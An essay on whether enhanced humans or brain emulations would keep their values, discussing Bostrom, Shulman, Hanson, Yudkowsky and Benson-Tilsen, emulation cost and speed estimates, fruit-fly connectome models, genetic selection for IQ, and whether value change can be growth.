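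David Chalmers reached a similar view with a shorter argument in his philosophical paper on the singularity. He expected minds that began as humans, whether enhanced or emulated, to keep the basic values of the people they came from, though less basic values might shift with their circumstances. They would inherit human faults too, but he thought people at least understand those faults. His argument is about the values such minds start with, and it gives no special reason to think those values would survive a long series of upgrades.

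Bostrom dealt with that problem more directly in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "augmentation" to mean making a system more intelligent when its motives are already acceptable. This avoids having to write good motives into a new system, which nobody knows how to do. He worried that the motives might not survive the enhancement, particularly in a brain-like system that its makers only partly understood. He was also unconvinced that emulation should come first. A society of uploads would probably go on to build AI from scratch, so humanity would have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Success in the first might make the second safer, but it would have to reduce the second's risk by at least as much as the first had added.

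### Upgrading the uploads or putting them to work

People who want uploads first may have either of two plans in mind. In one, the uploads improve their own minds in stages until they are superintelligent. This plan faces Nesov's dilemma, because uploads that start with human values still need to know how to rewrite their minds without losing those values.

Under the other plan, nobody edits the uploads. They stay as intelligent as they were before uploading, and they use their speed and numbers to work out the missing theory of preference. Most of the argument that upgrading a mind is no easier than building one doesn't apply to this plan, but people of ordinary human intelligence still have to solve the problem.

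Shulman suggested an ambitious version of this second plan. Emulations might make it possible to form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single authority with no rival or superior. A singleton could hold back AI development everywhere while its members spent billions of subjective years on making AI safe. Shulman thought this might be the most likely route to a good outcome if safe AI is vastly harder to build than AI in general, or if learning to build safe AI also means learning to build unsafe AI.

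The second plan depends on Hanson's point that an upload can gain speed without any redesign, because engineers can run every part of the program faster by the same factor. The timing problem that one of Yudkowsky's commenters raised then appears only when the upload deals with something outside its simulation. For an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, a biological colleague's ten-second pause would last nearly three hours. Fast uploads would mostly have to work with each other, or slow down to talk to biological people.

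### A hundred copies for a year

Suppose a project scans one excellent researcher, makes 100 copies and runs them at 1,000 times human speed for one calendar year. Each copy lives through 1,000 years, so the project gets 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 person-years of work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They would need more than 200 years to do as much work.

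The copies would be very good at anything that needs only thought and a computer. They could prove theorems, write and test programs, read everything in their field and spend a decade criticizing each other's drafts. They could also study a mind in ways no philosopher has been able to, by running one of their own thoughts twice with a small difference and comparing the results.

Experiments on living tissue would be frustratingly slow for the copies. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical essay from 2026, notes that nerve cells grown in a dish take one to three months to mature. A month outside is 83 years for the copies, so waiting for a single experiment would take up someone's whole working life. If the theory of preference turns out to require many new facts about brains, most of the 100,000 years would be useless.

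A hundred copies of one person also share the same education, tastes and blind spots, so a mistake that seems natural to one will probably seem natural to all of them. The project could scan 100 different people instead, though this would require 99 more scans. A shortage of labour may also not be the main obstacle. Philosophers have argued about value for more than two thousand years and haven't produced anything like the precise theory that Nesov wanted. They may have lacked the mathematics, in which case a great deal of concentrated work could help, or the theory may need an idea that no unmodified human would have.

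Calling the copies unmodified is also a little misleading. The engineers don't alter them, but a thousand years of experience would change anybody, and Vinge doubted that a mind of fixed capacity could last that long without repeating itself. The project could restart each copy from the original scan every ten subjective years. If a fresh copy then needed two years to absorb its predecessors' notes, a fifth of the labour would go on reading. That seems worthwhile to get researchers whose values have had only ten years to shift. Restarting wouldn't remove the danger altogether, since a copy in its ninth year could still put a subtly bad idea into the notes.

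The thousandfold speed itself is doubtful. The 2026 essay estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, which many AI companies have used, mainly to hold the current state of every synapse (a connection between two neurons) in memory. The program would advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips would have to finish their calculations and exchange results before each new step. This limits the emulation to about five times human speed. At 1,000 times, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, but a single round trip across the network takes about ten times that long.

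At five times human speed, the 100 copies would produce 500 person-years of work in a year. The essay's middle estimate is 20,000 chips per copy, so they would need two million chips. At the essay's price of $2 per chip-hour, running them for the year would cost about $35 billion, or $70 million per person-year. To reach the original 100,000 person-years in one year, the project would need 20,000 copies and 400 million chips.

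These figures are the author's rough estimates, made with help from Claude, an AI system. They are for today's chips running a detailed model of every neuron. Nobody will emulate a human brain before chips improve, and a simpler model might do the same thinking with perhaps a thousandth of the computation. Even so, the delay in sending signals between chips will probably shrink more slowly than the cost of computing. The large speed-up is a guess about future hardware, though people who discuss fast uploads often treat it as a basic property of software.

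### How far brain emulation has come

Both plans require a working emulation of a human brain, and researchers haven't yet faithfully emulated even a fly's brain. But they have come closer than many people expected. In 2024 they completed a connectome, or full wiring diagram, of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its errors.

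Philip Shiu and his colleagues used this diagram to build a working model. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, fires when the total passes a threshold and then resets. The diagram determines which neurons connect and by how many synapses, and software estimates from the images which chemical each neuron uses. All the neurons share the same electrical properties, because nobody can measure them one by one. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, the modellers tuned one number, the overall strength of a synapse, until sugar on the fly's taste cells activated the neuron that extends its feeding tube about as strongly as it should. The model then made 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, and 91 per cent were correct.

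That is a remarkable result for such a crude model, but its neurons are silent until stimulated, it lacks most of the brain's slower chemical signals, and it can't learn. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, compares a connectome to a wiring plan. The plan shows which wire goes where and how many times it touches its neighbour, but not how strong the signal is at each contact, how that strength changes as the animal learns, or what a burst of octopamine (a chemical that alters how insect neurons respond) would do to the whole system.

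In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a simulated fly walking, cleaning its head, turning towards a smell and eating. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model Eon published came from Shiu's 2024 paper, and Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body.

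That connection matters because a body can move convincingly even when the wrong brain controls it. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and his colleagues joined a tiny worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the walk had to come from the trained network rather than the worm's brain, and the experiment taught the researchers nothing about either animal.

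Somebody judging a human upload could make the same mistake. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. They contrast it with a language model trained on a person's diary, which might write exactly like the diarist but would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one that isn't in the diary. If the woman in the clinic had kept a diary, a program trained on it could talk tenderly about her children, but its answers would be much less reliable in a situation she had never written about. People relying on uploads would mainly want to know how they behave in situations nobody has faced.

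Brain maps are still improving. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, made by Google, the Janelia research campus and others. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in full detail so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which makes up about 0.2 per cent of the brain and holds nearly as many neurons as an entire fly brain.

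Estimates of the time and money needed to map a whole mouse brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust thought it might take 17 years, with human correction alone costing $7–21 billion. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, estimates about five years and $100 million. He credits gels that swell brain tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better tracing software. Eon says it will emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, which is hard to believe if the map alone takes five.

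Modellers also need a way to work out how each neuron in a map behaves. Researchers can record from about a million mouse neurons at once, roughly one per cent of the brain. Light scatters too much in deep tissue for them to reach the rest, and Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no way to record from the whole brain. Modellers would have to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, and they can't yet do this reliably even in small animals.

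For humans, the largest sample at this level of detail is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. It contains around 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully corrected 104 of them. Engineers have run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, about 86 billion, but the neurons were highly simplified and one of the largest such simulations, in 2024, ran at about 1/120 of real time. Schons now thinks that people reading his essay will probably live to see a human brain running on a computer, in the next few decades and not the next few years. (The 2025 report leaves out the question of whether an emulation would preserve anyone's personality.)

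### Copies that are slightly wrong

Shulman's all-or-nothing argument works only if an emulation with the wrong motives would also fail at its job. Benson-Tilsen doubts this because he thinks that the older structures beneath the cortex carry much of what people value, and that they are harder to model than the cortex. A team might therefore produce an upload that talks, plans and does mathematics but only roughly reproduces the person's fear, attachment and pleasure. That upload could be very useful, which would give its makers a strong reason to stop before modeling the older structures accurately.

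If an upload were a bad enough approximation of the original person, friends would notice. Somebody who never felt fear or pleasure, for example, would have trouble getting through an ordinary day. The worrying case is an upload that seems normal but cares about some things a little less than the original did.

The same might happen through the way the upload learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes the moment-to-moment activity of neurons from the slower rules by which their connections change over hours and days. Moment-to-moment activity seems fairly robust, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The slower rules are more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and drugs such as Valium interfere with forming memories. If an upload's learning rules were slightly off, it might pass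 every test on its first day and then change unpredictably over the following months.

Scientists can't easily check these rules. To see a synapse clearly enough, they have to preserve and cut up the tissue, so they can't watch the same synapse change over a week. Most current models keep all the connections fixed, which avoids the problem. An upload built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories and would be useless as a researcher.

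So the plan to leave uploads unmodified is less safe than it first appears. The uploaded researchers have to learn, so their makers have to get the learning rules right, and when the uploads run at high speed, any error can grow over many subjective years. Restarting them often would give each copy less time to go wrong, but it wouldn't fix a distortion present from the start.

In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) considered the possibility that early emulations won't be good enough. He wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane. But since progress might be gradual, people could have useful emulations well before they had faithful ones, and he asked whether the untrustworthy ones could help make better ones. This is most promising for work that outsiders can check,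 such as tracing neurons or proving theorems. It is less promising for judging whether a new emulation has the right motives, because the people in charge couldn't check that judgement and would have to trust the untrustworthy emulations.

### What competition would favour

Even if every upload were a perfect copy and none of them drifted, the population could still change. A commenter in the 2010 thread argued that uploads who altered themselves to multiply faster would replace those who kept human values, and suggested that an upload could make more copies of itself by deleting its humour and empathy. When someone replied that humour and empathy are probably useful to human minds, the commenter conceded that the example was weak but kept the general point. Uploads could edit themselves far more precisely than people can now, and they would live in an environment that evolution never prepared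 anyone for.

A small advantage in growth would be enough for one kind of upload to far outnumber another, even if no individual changed its mind about anything. Suppose one kind doubles its numbers every year, and another, which never takes time off to see friends, multiplies by 2.2. If they start out equal in number, the second kind will outnumber the first by more than ten to one after 25 years.

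Bostrom had worried about this in his essay "The Future of Human Evolution". He described uploads that hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised programs because the programs do it better. Eventually, the most successful beings would have no room left for play, art or love, and might not even be conscious. He saw a singleton, an authority without rivals, as the way to prevent this, since only such an authority could forbid a change that gives its users an advantage.

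Hanson's *The Age of Em* is much calmer about a world of this sort. Most of his uploads are copies of a few hundred very productive people, and they work long hours for little more than it costs to run them. He takes selection seriously and expects it to decide which people get copied. But he expects uploads to remain recognisably human throughout the period he describes, because nobody will understand brains well enough to improve them much. This is Shulman's point about spaghetti code again, applied to an entire economy. The obvious reply is that selection doesn't require understanding. Somebody could make random small changes to thousands of copies and keep the few that worked better. Hanson expects nearly all random changes to do harm, which may be right, but a company that can discard failures at almost no cost needs only a few successes. (Whether it would be allowed to treat people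 that way is another matter.)

The superorganisms that Shulman described would need no editing. An upload with many close copies may be willing to let its owner delete it when a task is done, because its copies will carry on. A group whose members all feel this way could coordinate better than an ordinary firm or army, and each member might still be as kind as the original person.

Selection has little time to act in a single project that runs 100 researchers for a year and then stops, but plenty in a market where anyone may copy and edit uploads for decades. Those who favour the research plan therefore need the project to finish before the market develops, or to stay well ahead of it.

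### When part of a brain is enough

Emulating a person requires several kinds of knowledge, and an AI company could use some of them long before anyone completed an upload. The result would be neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's working principles without copying any particular person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, notes that an AI built from only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike a human.

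*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the safety of emulation, neuromorphic AI and AI built from the ground up. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI was probably the most dangerous. Unlike an upload, it wouldn't inherit a person's motives, and its designers wouldn't understand it as well as they might understand an AI built from the ground up. If he is right, a research programme that stalls just short of emulation could leave the world worse off than if it had never started.

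Neurons are hard to model, so a team that doesn't know how some part of the brain works can train an artificial network to replace it, adjusting the network until the whole system performs well. This process rewards capability, and a capable system may not be like the person it was meant to copy. It might think like her for half a minute but no longer resemble any person after a year of learning by rules unlike the brain's.

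Some people who accept the danger reply that some of the research is more dangerous than the rest. A map of a person's neural wiring is essential for copying that person, but by itself it may be of little use to an AI designer. Knowing how neurons learn would be far more useful to the designer. So a cautious funder could pay for scanning first and leave the study of learning until last. This would only delay the problem, because an adequate upload must be able to learn. Scanning would also probably produce large amounts of data on brain structure, from which AI developers might borrow ideas.

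The other reply is that AI developers no longer seem to need help from brain research. The 2026 essay estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The precise number means very little, but the assumption behind it is that neuroscience now contributes little to progress in AI. That assumption looks more reasonable than it did in 2010, when nobody knew whether AI would require a better understanding of the brain.

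But if AI developers don't need to understand the brain, they will probably build human-level AI well before anybody can emulate a person. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, wrote that the available forms of human enhancement could keep people level with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most. He also expected that advanced AI could develop whole brain emulation quickly. The 2026 essay estimates that this would take at least six months, and more realistically over a year, because even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for cells to grow and for machines to slice and image the tissue.

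The essay concludes that uploads could matter only if governments agreed to halt AI development and kept that agreement until the uploads were ready and had done their work. That might take decades if people had to develop emulation without help from advanced AI. If governments could keep such an agreement, they could probably also limit who copies and edits uploads, which would remove much of the danger from competition.

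## The case for moderately enhancing biological humans

A halt of several decades would also be long enough for a generation of children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen hopes to use the time to raise the exceptionally clever people he calls for in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. (He wrote a later *FAQ* for readers who object that AI will come too soon for this to help.)

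The enhanced people would need to be just clever enough to work out how to build a good AI or stop a bad one. He therefore only needs to know whether people slightly cleverer than anyone who has ever lived would still have roughly the same values as other people.

### One person in a trillion

Psychologists scale IQ so that the average is 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people vary, is 15 points. His target of seven standard deviations above the mean would therefore be an IQ of 205. No test can measure an IQ that high, so the figure really describes how rare such a person would be. About one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the mean, or roughly eight people now living. At seven, it is about one in a trillion. He wants many people at that level, but only about a hundred billion people have ever been born, so chance has probably never produced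 one.

He would stop there because changing the process that makes humans carries many risks, and he thinks seven standard deviations above the mean is enough. In reply to readers, he said eight might be all right. He reasoned that people can already reach six, so it would be surprising if going slightly further were impossible.

In one reply, he explained why he thinks the step is small. Suppose intelligence depended on 10,000 places in the genome, each with a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common. An average person would have 5,000 helpful versions, and the standard deviation would be 50 (the square root of 10,000 × ½ × ½). Someone at his target would have 5,350. He said that people with 5,250 or 5,300 are fine, and he found it strange to suppose that another 50 would suddenly cause major psychological problems.

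This is a bit too reassuring. A person with one-in-a-billion intelligence has usually had non-genetic luck too, such as in how their brain developed, so their genes are less extreme than their intelligence. Benson-Tilsen thinks genes explain over 70 per cent of the variation in IQ. If the figure is 70 per cent, raising a child with average luck to his target would take about 5,420 helpful gene variants, which is more than eight standard deviations on the genetic scale. No one could hit the target exactly, either. If a group averaging seven standard deviations above average varied as much as other people do, about one in 44 would be above nine, a level he considers potentially quite dangerous to aim for.

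He estimates that genetic selection would fall well short of his target. Geneticists can add up the known variants in a genome to get a score that explains about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about 0.35. Raising the score by ten standard deviations through selection would therefore raise expected IQ by a little over three standard deviations, or the 50 points he mentions. With average parents, this gives an IQ of 150, which about one person in 2,300 already reaches. Plenty of these people are available to study, and nobody thinks they are indifferent to their children. Reaching seven standard deviations would take about twice as much selection, a more predictive score, or parents well above average.

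A reader who had researched enhancement said that scientists had made the neural stem cells of mice divide more often, which gave the mice bigger but badly disordered brains and made them unusually antisocial and aggressive. The reader concluded that pushing genes beyond the range of activity found in living people would be a bad idea, but that giving someone the best known version of every intelligence gene seemed great. Benson-Tilsen expected even this to go quite badly, because a person fifteen standard deviations from the average would probably be more like the mice. He said he was wildly guessing, however, and neither of them could say at what point enhancement would become dangerous.

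### What each method would change

Benson-Tilsen is confident about only one method, choosing genes before birth. Technicians could take cells through repeated rounds of the gene-shuffling that normally produces eggs and sperm, keeping the best cells each time. If biologists learn to do this in the laboratory, he thinks the procedure would take very roughly $100,000 and a few months. The main obstacle is that the chosen cell also needs the right epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that control which genes a cell uses. Nobody fully understands which marks an embryo needs or how to give them to a cell.

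This method combines thousands of small changes. Each is already common in living people, so it has occurred alongside many different mixtures of the others. That partly answers Yudkowsky's point about parts that evolved around one another, though nobody has tried combining so many of the helpful versions. Benson-Tilsen admits that the child can't consent. He adds that parents could also give the child genes for exceptional health and sanity. But selecting for sanity would probably affect temperament, so the parents would be choosing more than the child's intelligence.

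The woman in the clinic was born too early for this. If doctors edited the same variants into her brain cells, Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations. The editing tools are hard to deliver, they damage DNA, and they would miss many cells. Only some of her neurons would have the new variants, and she could learn little about such a brain from studies of naturally clever people. In a comment on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a developer says his company has found ways to edit more efficiently, and that making many edits at once is a key technology for both adults and embryos.

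She might instead take signalling molecules, chemicals that switch on whole programmes of genes, somewhat as hormones do. Benson-Tilsen wonders whether they could bring back a child's ability to learn, but says he hasn't looked into this enough to know whether it makes sense, and that nobody knows what harm it might do. Children also absorb their loyalties and their sense of right and wrong during this period of easy learning, so regaining the ability might make the woman more open to new values, which she doesn't want.

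He expects little from connecting brains to computers, because programmers don't know how to write code that does anything useful with a mind's signals. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the technology is far from ready. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they point out that a screen already puts information into a brain quite efficiently, and that an implant would have to connect that information properly with the person's existing thoughts and skills.

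Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons already organise themselves around new connections. Engineers could wire together two people's brains, and he thinks this might need only about a hundredth as many connections as rewiring one brain. Each person could keep their own circuits and still influence the other in ways neither could inspect. If the woman's partner cared less about honesty than she did, it isn't obvious whose standard would guide their joint decisions.

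New brain tissue has a similar problem, because neurons grown in a dish have not been shaped by her life with her children. They would presumably learn from the circuits around them, if they connected at all. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* who had spent years working on enhancement warned that wrongly connected neurons cause more trouble than missing ones. New connections that grow after a brain injury sometimes make the patient worse.

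Benson-Tilsen compares the methods in a table with a column for value drift, but he stresses that the numbers are made up. His written reasoning supports only a rough ranking. Emulation is by far the riskiest, and the other methods all start from a normal brain. Among those, choosing genes before birth looks safest for values, since it uses variants that already work in people. The signalling molecules are probably the hardest to judge.

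### Is this the same problem again?

The reader who doubted that even a human could become more intelligent without changing preferences made an exception for a mind that only gets faster. Benson-Tilsen agreed that values were at stake but argued, for several reasons, that enhanced humans still have major advantages over a newly built AI.

The case for moderate enhancement starts from the point that the people being enhanced are human. They have a childhood, a stomach, a body with human sensations and a brain with built-in empathy, and the methods change these only slightly. The argument is strongest for genetic enhancement, which comes before childhood. Parents and friends would help form the child's values in a brain that was already cleverer, much as they do with gifted children now. The argument is weaker for an adult, who already has values and would be changing the brain that holds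 them. It also weakens with each further upgrade, because the tenth would change a brain that nine others had already altered.

*Biological superintelligence: a solution to AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the idea of starting from humans much further, to uploads, implants, engineered brains in larger skulls and even neuromorphic AI. It claims that such minds would avoid the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the right goals) entirely. But a brain organised roughly like a human one doesn't guarantee human values, since the aggressive mice behaved differently from other mice despite having brains organised in roughly the same way.

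Benson-Tilsen also relies on the limit set by the size of the skull. One person has one pair of hands, one voice and perhaps one and a half threads of attention, so a single enhanced human can't do much without other people. This protects everyone else if her values change, but it doesn't stop them from changing. The limit weakens once she can connect to other brains or to tissue in a vat, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that it may apply less to some brain-to-brain connections.

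A greater difficulty is that, under his plan, these people would set the goals of an AI whose size isn't limited by a skull. Suppose one of them cares slightly less about strangers than most people. That might never matter in an ordinary career, but it could matter enormously when she is setting the goals of a superintelligence, even if she never becomes any cleverer.

Another of his answers was that people can rewrite very little of their own thinking. They can adopt a habit such as checking borderline cases, and perhaps shape their concepts by inventing good words. But they can't order their brain to reassign groups of neurons to a new task, and drugs change how neurons behave only very crudely. An AI that can edit its own code doesn't have this limit. The limit is a good reason to doubt that one enhanced person would quickly make herself unrecognisable, but it only restricts what she can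 change through introspection. She could study brains as a scientist and ask a surgeon to make the changes, and in the imaginary case she has gone to a clinic.

Benson-Tilsen thinks people could also control the pace. Doctors can add a few more connections, neurons or gene variants at a time, and he expects the results to change fairly smoothly. AI developers don't know which adjustment would produce a creative thinker without also starting a runaway improvement. The comparison seems fair, but values may not change as smoothly as intelligence. Some methods are also easier to undo than others. A doctor may be able to turn down an implant that makes a patient colder towards her family, but parents choose a child's genome once and may wait twenty years to learn what kind of adult it helped to produce.

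Someone also has to keep the increase small. In *FAQ: why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, Benson-Tilsen writes that a method that really raises general intelligence a little could probably be developed into one that raises it a lot. He means this to encourage more ambitious work, but it also implies that a country that had promised only small improvements would probably have most of what it needed to make large ones.

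Finally, he argued that people can see how enhanced humans turn out. Geneticists can learn which variants are more common among sociopaths, and parents can select against those variants. He called this "icky" and said it would need extreme care, but asked whether the forces that now shape new people's values are so good. This may work for variants with visible effects in millions of living people, but it will be less reliable at seven standard deviations, where there is nobody to study, and for changes less striking than sociopathy. Benson-Tilsen himself later suggested that ordinary people might be worse at telling when a very enhanced person is lying, which would add to the difficulty.

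### One upgrade leading to the next

Much of the reassurance that moderate enhancement offers depends on stopping there. But one reader wrote that "We don't need 7SDs to get 7SDs", meaning that a smaller increase might eventually lead to an increase of seven standard deviations. If average intelligence rose by two standard deviations, many more clever people would work on enhancement and find the next improvement, and humans might have their own intelligence explosion.

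Benson-Tilsen's answer was mainly about time. Most of the easier improvements take a generation, and even an adult who suddenly became much smarter might need ten years to master a new field. He thought humanity had somewhere between zero and three generations before AI killed everyone, so he wanted to develop the strong methods directly. His answer doesn't show that the cycle would be safe if there were time for it. If governments halted AI for a century, as he would like, people would also have time to enhance several generations in turn. Each generation would then have to agree to keep his limit of seven standard deviations.

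Unlike the woman's ten changes, the genetic version would not alter anyone's brain after birth, so no adult would wake from a treatment caring less about her family. Each generation would choose the genes of the next and raise it. Values could still shift over a few generations, since parents whose own values had changed slightly might choose genes and teach their children accordingly, but values already shift between generations. Each new mind would also grow up among people who could argue with it, at least while it was not too far ahead of them.

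### Yudkowsky's change of emphasis

In January 2009, Yudkowsky complained about people who asked why nobody just augmented humans instead of building AI, "as if it wouldn't be a desperate race against madness." In a 2023 interview, he recommended almost exactly that, saying that making people smarter had a chance of going right, while making an extremely smart AI had no realistic chance at that point. He said a sane planet would shut down AI development and work on enhancing human intelligence. He would have exempted AI that dealt only with biology and had not learned from internet text. He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people to grow up, and he expected everyone to die because the world would not do what he suggested.

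By 2025 he and Soares were more specific on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*. They describe humans as "pre-aligned" in a way AIs are not, because the smartest people have the same basic concern for others as everyone else. They expect no major "human alignment" problem with modestly enhanced people, though the ordinary problems of getting people to work together would remain, including the risk that some would seize power. They think these problems are manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, become smarter only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. They are very uncertain whether the plan would work, and present it as the most promising of several options the world should explore.

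Much of this position is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier views. In December 2002, he wrote that he would like research organisations to pursue human enhancement. In the 2009 essay, he also wrote that he was not against augmenting humans and that it could succeed by trial and error. The essay was aimed at people who wanted to be a hundred times as smart and would have to keep altering themselves to get there. In 2025, he and Soares ruled out going that far, writing that enhanced researchers would not have to keep their minds intact while becoming "vast superintelligences". They would need to go only one or two steps beyond Einstein and could then stop.

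He also thought the alternative had become worse. In 2009 he compared a tangled brain with an AI that careful designers might build from clean parts and prove correct. By 2023 companies were training AIs that he thought nobody understood. Someone could therefore have come to prefer enhancement over those years without changing their estimate of its danger to the enhanced mind.

But lower expectations of AI don't explain everything. In 2009 Yudkowsky used Williams syndrome and psychosis to argue that a slight imbalance in a brain can change what a person is drawn to or believes. If brains are that fragile, modest steps should worry him too. He and Soares now say that modestly smarter people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as the rest of us, but people with Williams syndrome also have essentially the same architecture. He may have decided that gathering thousands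 of common gene variants is much gentler than losing a piece of a chromosome, which is what causes Williams syndrome. That would be reasonable, but on the companion site he and Soares don't explain how his old warning fits with their new confidence.

Benson-Tilsen's support for enhancement is also not fully independent of Yudkowsky's. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, which he published as tsvibt in November 2025, lists his reasons for thinking that enhancement would reduce the danger from AI, and the first is partly that Yudkowsky says so.

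### How cleverer people might turn out worse

Benson-Tilsen also defends enhancement with a test for status quo bias that Bostrom helped devise. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would make it safer. It would be quite a coincidence if the present level were the best one, so a higher level is probably better. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks all change must be bad. But in January 2026 he argued against it himself, on the grounds that institutions and customs have adapted to people as they are, and a quick change in either direction could disrupt them. The test also doesn't show how large an increase would be safe.

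That answer comes from *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he lists every reason he can think of why enhancement might increase the danger. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him real pause.

Very unusual people might be harder to bring up well. A society teaches values through stories, examples and punishments that work on the people it already has. A child who sees through all of these by the age of nine may have little respect for them, and few friends who understand her. She could grow up lonely and contemptuous even if nobody altered her values and her genes gave her the usual human capacity for kindness. This makes a human childhood a less secure advantage than it seemed in his reply to the reader.

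He also worries about who would use the technology first. Parents who enhance a child despite public disapproval may be unusually reckless or overconfident, and may want to enlist the child in their cause. Adults who enhance themselves may be less humble than average and more hopeful about technology. Some enhanced people may become selfish or nihilistic if others persecute them. Even those whom everyone treats well could grow so used to being smarter than the people around them that they stop listening to correction. He suggests that unenhanced people might change too, losing hope that they have any say in the future and ceasing to care about it.

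Some of this would be easier to manage if an institution could choose whom to enhance, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine when they ask for visibly altruistic people. Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting enhancement to good people would be largely infeasible and morally fraught, so he asks whether it would still help if it were open to everyone. His preferred method would make choosing especially difficult because it enhances embryos, before anyone can observe whether they are altruistic.

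Intelligence might also grow without wisdom. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old with the strength of an adult. The child might not do much harm if it also had an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be a disaster. In practice people would be raising IQ, and one commenter pointed out that no test exists for wisdom. Another reader noted that several million people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. Whether they doubt the danger or prefer other work, their intelligence has not led them to do what Benson-Tilsen hopes enhanced people will do.

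*New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) includes a contributor's suggestion that a charity offering free cognitive upgrades could require recipients to accept an improvement in character as well. The contributor admitted that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. The requirement could also cause value drift. If a recipient thought it over and decided to become kinder, she would have lost nothing by her own standards. But if she accepted the change only because she couldn't otherwise afford the cognitive upgrade, her earlier self might never have endorsed it.

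Benson-Tilsen answers the worry about wisdom by arguing that wisdom and judgement are difficult mental work too, and that even values depend on understanding. He argues that better values often emerged only after especially insightful people did the groundwork. If so, he should expect the people he hopes to produce to disagree with the rest of us about some moral questions, and sometimes to be right.

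## The view that changed values can be growth rather than loss

If enhanced people are sometimes right when they disagree with everyone else about morality, then some changes in values are improvements, and a clinic that prevented all such changes would harm its patients. Few people at forty want exactly what they wanted at fifteen, and fewer would choose to return to their earlier values. In 2009, Yudkowsky warned that an upgraded person's goals might shift too gradually to notice. A commenter replied that this already happens to everyone, and that people don't mind because their goals have improved when judged by their new goals.

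Someone else replied that a person who deleted their own intelligence wouldn't regret that either. Being pleased with a change afterwards is weak evidence that it was growth. A better argument is that many people want to be corrected. The woman in the clinic would like to know if she is badly wrong about something, as many otherwise decent people once were about slavery. If engineers froze her moral opinions on the day she arrived, they would preserve her mistakes too. Her wish to discover those mistakes is one of her values, so to respect all her values, the engineers would have to let some of them change.

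Anyone who defends this view has to distinguish between two versions of her fifth treatment. In one, she becomes much better at understanding what other people go through. She had never thought much about prisoners, but now she can picture a day in a cell so vividly that she starts visiting them. In the other, the treatment dulls her empathy. She works and sleeps well, finds her friends' troubles rather boring, and doesn't want her old feelings back. Nearly everyone would call the first change growth and the second damage, but it is hard to find an explanation that also settles less obvious cases.

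### The quarrel over "preference"

Nesov's main opponent in the 2010 thread claimed that values would drift even if somebody did build a Friendly AI. The opponent argued that people really want the values they would have after becoming smarter and thinking for a long time. An AI would have to guess what those values are, but emulation would let people actually become smarter and find out. The opponent added that people should stay numerous and varied during this process, so that others could correct anyone who went badly wrong.

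Another participant thought this misdescribed the situation. People want what they prefer now, but they don't know what that is, partly because they aren't clever enough and haven't had time to work it out. Someone who learns more about her own preferences hasn't changed them. But nobody knew whether making people smarter would only help them learn their preferences or would also change them.

The opponent answered that people may also prefer to let their preferences evolve. Nesov called this a misuse of the word, since preference in his sense is fixed. He compared it to a program whose source code stays the same while it runs, although it may do things nobody could have foreseen from reading the code. A fixed preference could likewise require moral progress, and require people to achieve it by their own effort, without being told the outcome in advance.

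The opponent suggested calling Nesov's notion "exact preference" and the ordinary kind "complex preference" to keep the two meanings apart. Complex preferences are the messy wants and principles that people can report, such as the woman's lack of interest in prisoners, and they change all the time. If she would have cared about prisoners as soon as she understood their lives, then her exact preference included them all along, and the treatment only brought her complex preferences closer to it. In that case, both sides would count her prison visits as growth.

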